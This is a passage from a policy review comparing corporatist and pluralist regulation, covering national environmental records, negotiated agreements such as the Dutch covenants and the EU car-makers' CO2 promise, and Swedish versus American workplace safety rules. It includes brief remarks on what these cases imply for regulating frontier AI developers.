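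The evidence for the pluralist mechanism is no clearer. If pressure from campaigners drove results, countries with more environmental activism should have better records. Fiorino (2010), in *Explaining National Environmental Performance*, reviewed the research and concluded that environmental groups had often been crucial in particular countries, but that there was no clear association between activism and performance across countries. This may be partly because people organise where the problems are worst, which would hide some of the benefit of activism.

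### Studies that follow countries over time

Most early studies compared countries with one another over a single period. The standard corporatism scores did not change from year to year, so researchers could not easily study what happened when a country became more or less corporatist. Later studies used panel data, which follow the same countries over many years.

Neumayer (2003), in *Are left-wing party strength and corporatism good for the environment?*, studied air pollution in up to 21 OECD countries from 1980 or 1990, depending on the pollutant, to 1999. He found no consistent effect of corporatism. Pollution was lower where green and left-libertarian parties were stronger in parliament, and that result held across his tests.

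Jahn's view also changed once he had a corporatism index that varied by year. In *The Politics of Environmental Performance*, a 2016 book on 21 countries up to 2012, he described the effect as "highly conditional". The results in his related paper, *The Agenda Setting Power Model in Comparative Politics*, illustrate this. The paper's outcome is the yearly change in an index of air emissions, waste and water use, where a higher number is worse. Increases in corporatism had a coefficient of 1.48, significant at the 1% level, so countries that became more corporatist tended to do worse over the next few years. The level of corporatism had a coefficient of only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

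When Jahn analysed the earlier and later years separately, he found that corporatism was strongly harmful to environmental records until the 1990s and beneficial from the middle of that decade. He attributed the reversal to unions and employers' federations having by then added environmental issues to their programmes. On this account, these organisations first used their influence over members mostly to resist cleaning up, and later to promote it.

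The method makes these estimates less certain than they look. Jahn let the delay between cause and effect differ by country and chose the delays that best fitted the data. For corporatism, he fitted the delays both towards a beneficial effect and towards a harmful one, then reported the version with the larger test statistic. This makes a significant result easier to obtain. However, a simpler model with a fixed one-year delay also showed a harmful effect, with a coefficient of 1.17, significant at the 5% level.

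Scruggs found corporatism helpful in roughly the years when Jahn found it harmful, but the two results do not directly contradict each other. Suppose Austria was highly corporatist in 1975, stayed that way, and cut its pollution sharply over twenty years. Its record would strongly support Scruggs, who compared countries over long periods, but would add almost nothing to Jahn's estimate for changes in corporatism, because Austria's corporatism did not change. Jahn's index also leaves out recycling and wastewater treatment, which were two of Scruggs's six measures. Scruggs's results are better evidence on whether corporatist countries cleaned up more, while Jahn's estimate is better evidence on whether becoming more corporatist would help a country that is not, though a few years may be too short for new institutions to show results.

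### Corporatism or the welfare state?

Jordán used a different outcome, the ecological footprint of consumption. This is the area of productive land and water worldwide needed to supply what a population consumes and to absorb its waste, especially carbon dioxide. A country therefore doesn't reduce its footprint simply by closing its steelworks and importing steel. Jordán examined how much the footprint grew as consumption and investment grew in 20 Western countries from 1961 to 2015.

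| Group of countries | Growth in footprint for each 1% of economic growth |
|---|---|
| Nordic | 0.07% |
| Liberal (English-speaking) | 0.32% |
| Continental European | 0.42% |
| Southern European | 0.61% |

By 2011–2015, the Nordic countries' footprint, adjusted for economic growth, had risen 30% less than that of the continental countries. But the continental group, which includes Austria, Germany and Belgium, did no better than the liberal group, even though it was more corporatist, with an average score of 0.5 compared with −0.8. If corporatism were enough to produce a good record, the continental group should have done better than the liberal one.

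The Nordic countries also spend more on universal benefits, such as health care and family support, which do not depend on having had a job. They spent 15.4% of national income on these, compared with 12.3% in the continental countries. In a regression covering 1981 to 2015, Jordán found that each additional percentage point was associated with a 0.21-percentage-point reduction in the rate at which the footprint grew with the economy, significant at the 1% level. Work-related benefits such as pensions showed no such association, and corporatism had no significant effect in any version of the regression. Jordán argues that people with a secure safety net have less to fear from costly environmental policies, so more of them support them.

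A defender of corporatism could argue that unions bargained for generous benefits. If corporatism improves the environment through those benefits, a regression that holds benefits constant will hide that part of its effect. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the continental countries had corporatist institutions without the Nordic results. At most, corporatism helps the environment when it leads to one particular kind of welfare state.

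The choice of a footprint might also partly explain why Jordán and Scruggs disagree, since a country can clean up its own factories and import dirty goods. Imports are unlikely to be the whole reason, because Jordán found the same pattern for carbon dioxide from domestic production. The disagreement may also reflect a difference between the pollutants. A filter can remove most of the sulphur from a chimney, but cutting carbon dioxide usually means burning less fuel.

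### Seventeen countries and many explanations

With seventeen countries, two unrelated measures will show a correlation of at least 0.48 in either direction about one time in twenty. Each control variable leaves less information for estimating the other effects, and one unusual country can skew the result. Scruggs repeated the analysis without the most influential countries, with Western Europe alone, and with each of the six pollution measures left out in turn, but these checks could not enlarge the sample. Panel studies have more observations (Jahn's had about 650), but Sweden in 1991 is nearly the same case as Sweden in 1990, so the observations provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

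Many corporatist countries are also small, rich and often governed by the left, and each of these traits could affect pollution.

- **Size:** According to Fiorino, studies have found that smaller and more densely populated countries often do better. The United States and Canada are pluralist, but they are also enormous.
- **Wealth:** Scruggs, in *Sustaining Abundance*, found that higher income went with better performance up to a level somewhat below that of the United States, and with worse performance beyond it.
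- **Party politics:** King and Borchardt (1994), in *Red and Green*, studied air pollution and left-party strength in seventeen OECD countries, and Jahn counts their work among the studies that favour the left. Neumayer's results suggest that green parties matter more than traditional left parties.
- **Federalism:** Jordán found that federal countries, where regions share power with the centre, had worse records. The United States, Canada and Australia are all federal.

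A regression can separate these influences only if some countries combine them differently, for example a large, federal, conservative country with strong peak associations. Few such countries exist. The answer may also depend on which controls researchers include. In *Determinants of pollution*, Gassebner, Lamla and Sturm tried to address this by rerunning their regressions with many combinations of variables in a panel of up to 120 countries. They complained that most authors do not test how sensitive their findings are.

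Even if corporatism were firmly linked to cleaner air, that would not show that corporatist countries wrote stricter rules, because pollution also changes for other reasons. Scruggs chose to measure pollution instead of policies. In Jahn's model, a large shift in the share of fossil fuels changed environmental performance about three times as much as a large shift in corporatism did, and a change in economic growth had an even larger effect.

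Edenhofer argues in *Is corporatism clean or dirty?* that corporatism makes climate policy less strict where carbon-intensive industry is a large part of the economy, and stricter where green parties are serious competitors for votes. He also expects corporatist bargains to put more of the cost on consumers than on producers, especially in countries that trade a lot, which fits the theory that producers' organisations look after producers. If he is right, the same institutions have opposite effects in different countries and decades, which could explain the conflicting results.

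### What companies publish and what countries achieve

Liberal economies rely more on companies to act voluntarily, so their companies might be expected to do more. Meyer, in *Political Institutions, Multinational Corporations, and the Quest for Sustainable Capitalism*, a 2012 dissertation, tested this with 54 of the world's largest companies. He read each company's national websites in 21 countries and scored the environmental efforts they reported on twelve indicators. Other things being equal, a company's score was 1.72 times as high in a liberal market economy as in a coordinated one, where companies, unions and the state settle more by negotiation. (Coordinated economies overlap heavily with corporatist ones, but the category also includes Japan and Switzerland.)

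The national results showed the opposite. Meyer modelled carbon dioxide emissions from 1980 to 2008, controlling for income, population and EU membership. His estimates imply that a liberal economy emitted about 1.7 tonnes more per person than an otherwise identical coordinated one in 1980, and over 4 tonnes more in 2008. Emissions per person fell over time in the coordinated economies but did not clearly fall in the liberal ones.

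Meyer's comparison shows that the amount companies publish about their own efforts is a poor guide to a country's environmental record. It doesn't prove that those efforts were empty, because the 54 companies produce only part of their countries' emissions and their websites include only what they chose to publish. A company in Sweden may also report less because the law already requires what it would volunteer elsewhere. The coordinated economies' advantage disappears when emissions are divided by national income instead of population, and the Mediterranean countries had lower emissions than either group on both measures.

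### From a national average to one industry

The environmental records of Sweden and Austria are good evidence that strong producers' organisations do not make a good record impossible. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a government bargains with a single industry, because a national record combines the effects of thousands of factories, farms and households.

Frontier AI is especially unlike the average industry because it has only a handful of developers. They can detect free-riding among themselves more easily than thousands of factory owners can, but a single refusal also matters more. If Edenhofer is right, the industry's weight in the economy matters too. Corporatist bargaining would then be least likely to produce strict rules for an industry that the government considers vital to growth, unless voters had a strong party pressing for such rules.

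An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 990 of a country's 1,000 identical plants halve their emissions and the other ten double theirs. National emissions fall by 48.5%, and the country goes to the top of the rankings. For sulphur dioxide this is a success, because the ten plants add little to the total. But if any one plant could cause a catastrophe, the added risk from those ten could outweigh the improvement in the rest.

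## Did negotiated environmental agreements work?

Unlike a national record, a negotiated agreement has named parties, a target and a deadline. By the late 1990s the Netherlands, Germany and France alone had about 200 such agreements. *Long-Term Agreements* (2001), a paper from the European employers' federation UNICE, presented them as "a practical alternative to regulation". But the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), which drew on a set of new case studies, concluded that their environmental effectiveness was often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low.

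Both views had some support, because industries often met targets that they might have met anyway.

### What would have happened anyway

Factories become cleaner and more efficient without any policy, as companies replace old machines. Suppose that an industry's energy use per tonne of product would fall by 1% a year without an agreement. After ten years it would be down by almost 10%, so if the industry reports a 12% improvement under an agreement, the agreement has added about two percentage points. If the trend was really 1.2% a year, the agreement added less than one. Nobody can observe what the trend would have been without the agreement, and small errors in estimating it can account for the whole estimated effect.

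Comparing companies that joined a programme with companies that stayed out doesn't reliably show what the programme achieved, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose members cut their emissions by 30% and outsiders by 20%. If the members had already ordered equipment that would cut their emissions by 28%, the programme added two percentage points, not the ten that the comparison suggests. This selection bias usually makes voluntary programmes look more effective than they are, because joining is easiest for companies that already planned to make the promised cuts.

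But comparing members with non-members can also understate a programme's benefit. Heavily polluting companies may join to improve their reputations, which makes the members look worse. A programme may also push outsiders to improve, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Researchers often try to avoid these problems by comparing each company with its own earlier record, but that works only if there are good data from before the programme and enough companies joined or left during the years studied.

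### The Dutch covenants

The Netherlands offers the strongest case for negotiation. In 1989 its first National Environmental Policy Plan, which needed parliament's approval, set long-term pollution targets and divided them among sectors. Ministers then negotiated with each industry over how to meet its share. *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements* counts more than 70 such deals, usually called covenants, and *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* counts more than 100.

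The Dutch covenants had more legal backing than most agreements of this kind. They had the status of private contracts, so the authorities could enforce them in the civil courts. They also worked alongside environmental permits. In the chemical industry, for example, each participating firm submitted an environmental plan every four years and got a more flexible permit if the plan was acceptable. Two national federations represented all sectors of industry. Environmental groups, rather than a union, provided a partial counterweight. The government consulted them, subsidised some of them and increasingly relied on them to monitor the results.

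The best-documented Dutch agreements concern energy. *Evaluation of Efficiency Activities in the Industrial Sector* (Price, de la Rue du Can and Lu, 2010) describes 29 long-term agreements that covered about 1,250 establishments and 90% of industry's energy use. Most sectors promised to improve their energy efficiency by 20% between 1989 and 2000, although oil refiners promised only 10%. A state energy agency listed the measures that would pay for themselves in each sector and based the target on that list. It also reviewed each company's plan and yearly data. A company that missed its target faced no penalty and got extra help. One that failed to submit a plan or report its data could lose its place in the agreement, and with it an exemption from certain permit rules.

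Average efficiency improved by 22.3%, slightly more than promised. A 2002 evaluation found that the agreements were largely or entirely responsible for 30% to 40% of the energy savings, which would be about seven to nine of the 22 percentage points. Some of that effect was probably due to the subsidies that came with the agreements, including a generous tax deduction for energy-saving equipment. The government also missed a separate goal of cutting industry's total carbon dioxide emissions by 3%, because production grew and the agreements set targets only for energy use per unit of output.

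The largest energy users moved to a different agreement, a covenant signed on 6 July 1999, in which they pledged to be among the most energy-efficient in the world by 2012. In return, the government agreed not to impose extra national measures on them for energy saving or carbon dioxide, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant*. Every four years, each company hired outside experts to establish the best practice abroad, and an independent authority verified the experts' work.

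The target was weak. Companies promised to match the world benchmark for energy efficiency, but they were already 3.7% better than it on average when the covenant began, according to *Dutch Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant*, a study the consultancy CE Delft wrote for a Dutch environmental group. Their efficiency then improved by only 0.5% a year from 1999 to 2007, and CE Delft expected them to be 0.7% worse than the benchmark by 2012. They paid a reduced energy tax throughout. In refining, primary metals and chemicals, companies saved less energy than they would have on the trend without a covenant.

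The parties abandoned the covenant in 2008. Price and colleagues attribute this to poor performance and a clash with the European Union's emissions trading system, a law that had covered many of the same plants since 2005. The Dutch government had promised not to regulate, but it could not promise this on behalf of the EU.

Smaller companies had stayed with the older type of agreement, and their efficiency improved by about 2.4% a year. In the text of the next covenant, published by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO (2008), the signatories call the long-term agreements "more than successful" and credit them with efficiency gains of 2% a year over 15 years. They were assessing their own agreements, but the contrast with the benchmarking covenant is large enough to take seriously.

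Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, found that the attitudes of companies' decision-makers and attention to keeping costs down explained much of the difference between more and less successful Dutch covenants. The ambition of the target may also have mattered. The finding about attitudes is rather discouraging for other governments because it suggests that covenants worked best in industries that were already willing. Bressers and colleagues also caution that some of the lessons may apply only in more corporatist settings.

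### German industry's climate declarations

In 1995 the main German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 20% by 2005, and the government signalled it would hold back an energy tax. According to the European Environment Agency's *Germany*, the cut was in "specific" emissions, meaning emissions per unit of output, measured against 1987. A revised declaration in 1996 moved the base year to 1990 and let the associations use energy use instead of emissions as the measure. The declarations had no legal force. The associations were collectively responsible, so a company that did nothing faced no penalty of its own.

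Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, compared the commitments with the statistics and found that industry had already reached most of its 2005 commitments in 1994 and 1995, before it signed the revised declaration. The choice of base year helped, because the closure of many inefficient East German factories after reunification in 1990 counted towards the total. An economic research institute monitored progress from 1996, but even perfect monitoring would only have confirmed that companies were meeting commitments that required very little of them.

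The government asked for more in the next round. In the agreement of 9 November 2000, described in the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, industry promised to cut carbon dioxide by 28% by 2005 and greenhouse gases by 35% by 2012, both from 1990 levels. In return, the government postponed regulation and took industry's efforts into account in its energy tax. It had introduced that tax, with reduced rates for manufacturers, in 1999 despite the earlier declarations.

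In Germany, the promise was explicitly a way to delay a law, and the delay lasted until EU emissions trading began in 2005. The German case fits the threat model poorly. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* argues that German governments usually had the parliamentary support to make a threat of legislation believable, yet it finds that most German agreements had undemanding targets and left outside groups out of the talks. A believable threat may achieve little if the officials making it don't want much and nobody else in the talks is asking for more.

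### The car-makers' promise

In 1995 the European Commission adopted a strategy for reducing carbon dioxide from cars, based on industry promises, consumer information and taxes. New cars then emitted an average of 186 grams per kilometre. In 1998 the European car-makers' association, ACEA, promised to cut its members' average by 25%, to 140 grams, by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise a year later, for 2009. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to emission standards, the three associations' members sold about 90% of the cars in the EU.

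The promise was precise, and from 2000 a European law required governments to collect the emissions figures for new cars. But the target applied only to each association as a whole, so BMW or Fiat could miss it by any margin without breaking an obligation of its own. The agreement also set no fines.

The figures below come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

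| Average for new cars, g of CO2 per km | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers | 169.2 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 157.0 | **152.3** | 145.1 |
| Japanese makers | 179.6 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | **142.6** |
| Korean makers | 184.2 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | **141.8** |

The deadline years are in bold. European makers achieved about three-quarters of the promised cut and missed their target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came within three grams of theirs, though the financial crisis helped by pushing buyers towards smaller cars in 2009.

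The pace of improvement is more informative than the final shortfall. From 2000, European makers needed to cut 3.7 grams a year to reach 140 on time. They cut about 2.1 a year up to 2004 and only 0.5 a year over the next two years. In February 2007 the Commission announced it would propose a binding law, and over the three years to 2009 the average fell by 4.9 grams a year. Effort faded once the agreement was in place and returned when legislation looked likely, as the threat model predicts. But the threat of a law may not explain all of the improvement. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, credits the new fuel-saving models of that period to the coming law, but also to record oil prices and new carbon-based car taxes in several countries.

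The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a fleet average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which applied in full from 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and required the Commission to publish every manufacturer's result. The fine per car was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by five grams would owe €235 million. From 2019 every gram over the target cost €95, so the same miss would cost €475 million.

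Lobbying also influenced the law. The EU's objective had been 120 grams by 2012, but the regulation left ten grams of the cut to other measures, such as better tyres and biofuels. In 2012 only 65% of a manufacturer's new cars counted towards its target, a standard that the industry as a whole had already met in 2009, according to the European Commission. Each very low-emission car counted as three and a half cars at first, and manufacturers with small sales could get easier targets. The law was much firmer and somewhat stricter than the promise it replaced, but less strict than the original objective.

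Average emissions in the official laboratory test then fell below 130 grams two years early. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, later estimated that by 2015 cars emitted about 40% more on the road than in the test, up from less than 10% in 2001. Part of the measured drop therefore came from companies getting better at the test. Heavy fines give companies a strong reason to exploit any weakness in how the regulator measures compliance.

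Whether the promise delayed the law depends on what European governments would have accepted in 1998. The regulation first became binding five years after the Commission announced it. On the same timetable, a law begun in 1998 would have applied from 2003, nine years earlier than the actual one. But car-making countries might well have blocked it. The agreement also helped prepare for the regulation, which adopted the same kind of target and built on the monitoring system that governments had set up to track the promise.

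### American programmes

The United States has very few agreements of the Dutch or German kind. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* found only one major example, Project XL, in which the Environmental Protection Agency offered individual plants more flexible rules in return for better results. The agency wasn't sure that Congress had given it the authority, and citizens could challenge the deals in court. It could reduce the risk of lawsuits by bringing outside groups into the talks, but the talks then took so long that companies sometimes lost more than they gained. A separate attempt to negotiate limits on fumes from paint failed in the 1990s because the manufacturers were too different to agree on a common target.

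American voluntary programmes therefore mostly took other forms. In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets, but federal law already required them to report their releases publicly each year. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

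However, the programme measured its progress from 1988, so its reported progress included cuts that companies had made before it existed. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) corrected for companies' decisions to join and still found that the programme had reduced chemical companies' releases. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out, and found that taking part had not reduced the chemical industry's emissions. At least some of the voluntary programme's apparent success was therefore due to legislation.

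The Climate Challenge, which began in 1994, was an agreement between the Department of Energy and electricity companies to limit greenhouse gases. Each company chose its own pledges, and none faced a penalty. Congress had dropped a broad energy tax the year before, so the companies faced little threat of legislation. Eric Welch, Allan Mazur and Stuart Bretschneider (2000) found no effect on carbon dioxide emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) also found no significant difference overall between members and non-members, but early joiners did more than late joiners and were under more political pressure in their home states. The programme ended in 2000 without leading to a federal limit on power stations' emissions.

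### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, involved no agreement with the government. The American industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but set no target for the reduction. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

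In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme's results using data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

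When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This is the main qualification to their finding, and it is often left out when the finding is quoted. Few companies joined or left during the period, however, so this test had little variation in membership to use. Members may also have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. There is only weak evidence that Responsible Care made members worse and none that it made them better, even though the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

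They attribute the poor results to opportunism. Membership made clean and dirty companies look alike, so a dirty company could benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for improvements. An earlier report in *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994), found similar collective-action problems in Australia's version of the programme and recommended a tripartite approach instead.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which had few members, little competition among them, and the backing of a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry's association had no comparable way to discipline a member, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

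In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had since replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. The voluntary scheme became stricter without a new law, after public criticism based on data the government had forced companies to publish.

### Which features mattered

| Agreement | Who checked | Cost of failing | Result |
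|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch long-term agreements | State energy agency | Loss of permit exemption, but only for not planning or reporting | Target met; 30–40% of savings due mainly to the agreements |
| Dutch benchmarking covenant | Independent authority | Tied to permits, but the target was easy | 0.5% a year, below trend in some sectors |
| German declarations | Research institute | None for a single company | Most goals reached before signing |
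| Car-makers' promise | Governments | None | Three-quarters of the European makers' cut |
| 33/50 | Public reports required by law | None | Target met early; the programme's share is disputed |
| Climate Challenge | Mostly the companies | None | No overall effect found |
| Responsible Care | The companies, at first | Expulsion, never used | Members did no better than outsiders |

Outside checking was clearly not enough, since the German declarations, the benchmarking covenant and the car-makers' promise all had it and all disappointed. King's summary of his later research, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial evaluation as one requirement, alongside outside pressure from campaigners or a possible law and some way of revising the rules. Checking matters most when the promise is demanding and someone is prepared to act on the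 result.

How the parties chose the target seems to matter at least as much. The Dutch long-term agreements started from goals parliament had approved and a state agency's estimate of what each sector could do. German industry offered its own figures, and the benchmarking covenant let companies aim for a standard they had already passed. A government that cannot estimate the trend for itself cannot tell whether it is getting anything in exchange for its promise not to legislate.

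Even the better programmes achieved fairly small gains. In *Reality Check* (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected evaluations of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They put the typical improvement at around 5% and found no convincing case of a dramatic one. More recently, the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) looked at 36 voluntary deals in *Evaluation of green deals for a circular economy* and found that they contributed to innovation but did not automatically bring environmental gains.

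A modest gain is still worth having if the alternative is no rule at all, but in several of these agreements the government also promised to hold back a law or a tax. An agreement need not include such a promise. The French government used agreements as trials for later legislation. Its agreement on scrapping old cars, for instance, was meant to find workable methods that could then become ordinary regulations. Companies that expect a law to follow have less reason to think that signing is all they will have to do, and legislators learn what is feasible before they write the rule.

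## Which system wrote stricter workplace safety rules?

Unions took part in Swedish bargaining over workplace safety, unlike in most of the environmental agreements, and their members were the people in danger. By Olson's argument, Swedish safety rules should therefore have been clearly stricter than American ones. Researchers who compared new rules one by one mostly found little difference. The two countries differed more in how many old rules they updated and in who checked that employers complied.

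### How Sweden and the United States wrote their rules

*Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (Kelman, 1981) compared the Swedish worker-protection agency with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces a 1970 American law. Swedish officials worked out rules in consultation with the union and employer confederations. *Incentives in Swedish work environment regulation* (Lyttkens, 1994) notes that until 1992, union and employer representatives together held the majority when the agency decided on rules. OSHA had to publish a proposal, take written comments, hold hearings and then usually defend the result in court against companies, unions or both.

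In *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?*, Kagan (1993) uses "adversarial legalism" to describe the American style, in which the parties and their lawyers dominate the process and can always threaten to go to court. In European agencies, lawyers seldom took part, and appeals to the courts were even rarer.

Despite these differences, Kelman found that the two agencies issued similar rules and that both usually chose the more protective option. Officials in both countries came largely from the safety professions and put protection ahead of cost. Apparently neither Swedish employers' seats in the process nor American employers' lawsuits had won them much leniency. Kelman attributed the difference in style to national values, mainly a Swedish tradition of deference to the state and an American habit of self-assertion.

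Vicente Navarro, a health-policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, objected in 1983 that this account left out power. He argued that Swedish rules protected workers more because Swedish labour was stronger. The history partly supports him. Klaff (2004), in *Evaluating Work*, describes how strikes and lockouts became more common in the 1960s than they had been for 40 years, and how Sweden responded in the 1970s by reforming its labour law, including the law on safety. The cooperative system's strength therefore came partly from conflict outside the negotiations.

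Studies of other countries produced findings closer to Kelman's. In *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated dangerous chemicals. American procedures were much more open, formal and expensive, but no country was consistently the strictest.

Joseph Badaracco's *Loading the Dice* (1985) followed vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, through those four countries and Japan. The American limit in workplace air had long been 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical privately told his counterpart at another producer, B.F. Goodrich, that he expected that level to injure people who breathed it every working day. In January 1974 Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm by emergency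 order that April, and in October it issued a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. Producers sued, arguing that they could not meet it, and lost within four months. The limit is still 1 ppm, according to *Regulations and Guidelines*, a summary by the federal toxicology agency ATSDR.

The European Community, which included three of Badaracco's other countries, adopted a limit of 3 ppm in 1978. The limit applied to the average over a whole year, which made it easier to meet because weeks of low exposure could offset weeks of high exposure. The adversarial system had produced the stricter rule within nine months. But the European governments had already tightened their national limits, largely through talks with industry, and exposure fell steeply in their countries too.

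A strict rule on vinyl chloride was likely under either system because the evidence was clear and the remedy was affordable. The chemical had few producers, and it caused a cancer so rare that the cases were hard to blame on anything else. American plants met the new limit mostly by containing the gas better, and their sales kept growing. The European Environment Agency describes the industry's response as very prompt once the cancer evidence was public, although companies had hidden earlier warnings for years.

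### Few new limits and many old ones

Comparing only the rules that agencies issued leaves out the ones they never issued. In 1971 OSHA adopted a list of existing exposure limits, which it then had to replace one substance at a time. Chelius (1983), in *The American experience with occupational safety and health regulation*, counted only 11 health hazards that the agency had addressed in over ten years. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances at once. Industry and unions sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all the limits because the agency had not justified each one separately.

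The backlog shows up in later comparisons. Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008) collected the limits of 18 governments and expert bodies in *Occupational exposure limits*. They divided each body's limit for a substance by the value on a reference list, mainly American values from 1946 and newer European ones, then averaged the ratios to give the body a score. A score of 0.3 means its limits were typically 30% of the reference values.

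| List of limits, 2001–2006 | Average level (lower is stricter) |
|---|---|
| Poland | 0.228 |
| Sweden | 0.286 |
| Finland | 0.301 |
| California | 0.326 |
| Germany | 0.352 |
| United Kingdom | 0.365 |
| European Union | 0.584 |
| OSHA (US federal) | 0.608 |

Swedish limits were on average less than half as high as OSHA's. This is compatible with Kelman's finding, since he studied new rules and most entries on OSHA's list were old. It also partly vindicates Navarro, because a worker handling one of the hundreds of ordinary solvents or dusts had better protection on paper in Sweden.

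The rest of the table gives corporatism less support. Britain, at the pluralist end of most scales, scored almost the same as Germany, and California did far better than the federal government. Poland's low limits probably owe more to Soviet-era toxicology, which counted subtler effects as harm, than to bargaining. Schenk and colleagues think OSHA's cumbersome procedure could well explain its high limits. The problem would then be a kind of pluralism in which any party can take any rule to court, rather than competition between interest groups in general.

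Sweden tightened its own limits more slowly after its corporatist arrangements broke down in the early 1990s, which suggests a possible link. Between 1969 and 1994 the average Swedish limit fell by 4% a year, halving about every 17 years. Between 1996 and 2005 it fell by only 0.5% a year, a rate that would take 139 years to halve it. According to *Occupational Safety and Health*, a Swedish Institute fact sheet, the employers' confederation ended its joint working-environment agreement with the unions in 1991 and signed no new one. The two sides lost their majority over the rules a year later.

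This timing is only weak evidence that the end of the bargaining slowed the cuts. It fits the idea that strong associations had been driving the limits down, but Schenk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that Sweden had already lowered the worst limits and further cuts would have improved health little for the money. Finland and Germany started with higher limits and lowered them much faster in the same years, and neither ended up below Sweden.

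### Who checks the workplace

The two countries had similar rules but enforced them differently. American inspectors cited and fined employers for the violations they found, while Swedish inspectors usually gave spoken instructions and seldom issued a binding order. Kelman nevertheless judged that compliance was no worse in Sweden.

American fines were too small and too rare to deter many employers. Boden calculated in *Unlocking OSHA's Potential* that OSHA's 1,100 inspectors visited 3% of the workplaces they covered in 1987. Even a factory or building site had less than a 20% chance of a visit in a given year, and the average penalty for a serious violation was about $200. The expected fine was therefore under $40 a year, and an employer saved money by ignoring any hazard that cost more than that to fix.

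Sweden had about 110,000 safety stewards, who worked in the places they monitored. Every workplace with five or more workers had to have one, and employers paid them for the time they spent on safety. According to OSHwiki, a European encyclopedia of workplace safety, unions also appoint regional representatives who can inspect small and medium-sized firms, partly at the government's expense. Stewards can notice brief or less visible hazards, such as someone removing a machine guard, that an inspector who comes every few years would miss.

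Since 1974, stewards have also had the right to stop work until a government inspector arrives if the work poses an immediate and serious danger to employees. Boden reports that they used this right about 100 times a year, equivalent to over 2,000 stoppages in a workforce the size of America's. It probably had influence even when stewards didn't use it, since an employer who knows that a steward can halt production has a reason to settle earlier. Kleinman (1984), in *Occupational Health and Safety*, reports that Swedish employers had more freedom than American ones in how they met a standard, but the safety committee or the stewards had to agree to the method.

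A state–industry bargain has neither of these. The government learns only what the company reports or an occasional inspector sees, and nobody inside the company has a legal right to say no. But the stewards' power is limited to danger to employees, so a steward at an AI developer could not use it against a model that endangered only the public.

Lyttkens thought even the Swedish system might have had quite small effects on safety, because the authorities would seldom use legal sanctions and so bargaining over a hazard could go on almost indefinitely. Swedish inspectors later became firmer. By the early 2000s, according to Klaff, more than 45% of their inspections led to written demands for improvement, though only about 20 cases a year reached a court.

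Americans have tried to copy the Swedish committees. Bills in Congress in the early 1990s would have required them in most workplaces, but employers feared that unions would use the committees to recruit members, and the bills failed. By the time Klaff wrote, thirteen states required committees, though in most of them the committees could only advise.

### What injury figures can show

Death rates from work accidents are weak evidence of which system had stricter safety rules. Klaff gives rates for 2002 of 1.4 per 100,000 workers in Sweden and 4.0 in the United States. But the rate in Austria, the other standard example of corporatism, was 4.5. American figures also include road crashes and murders at work, which exposure limits and machine guards don't prevent, and a country with more mining and logging will have more deaths under any rules.

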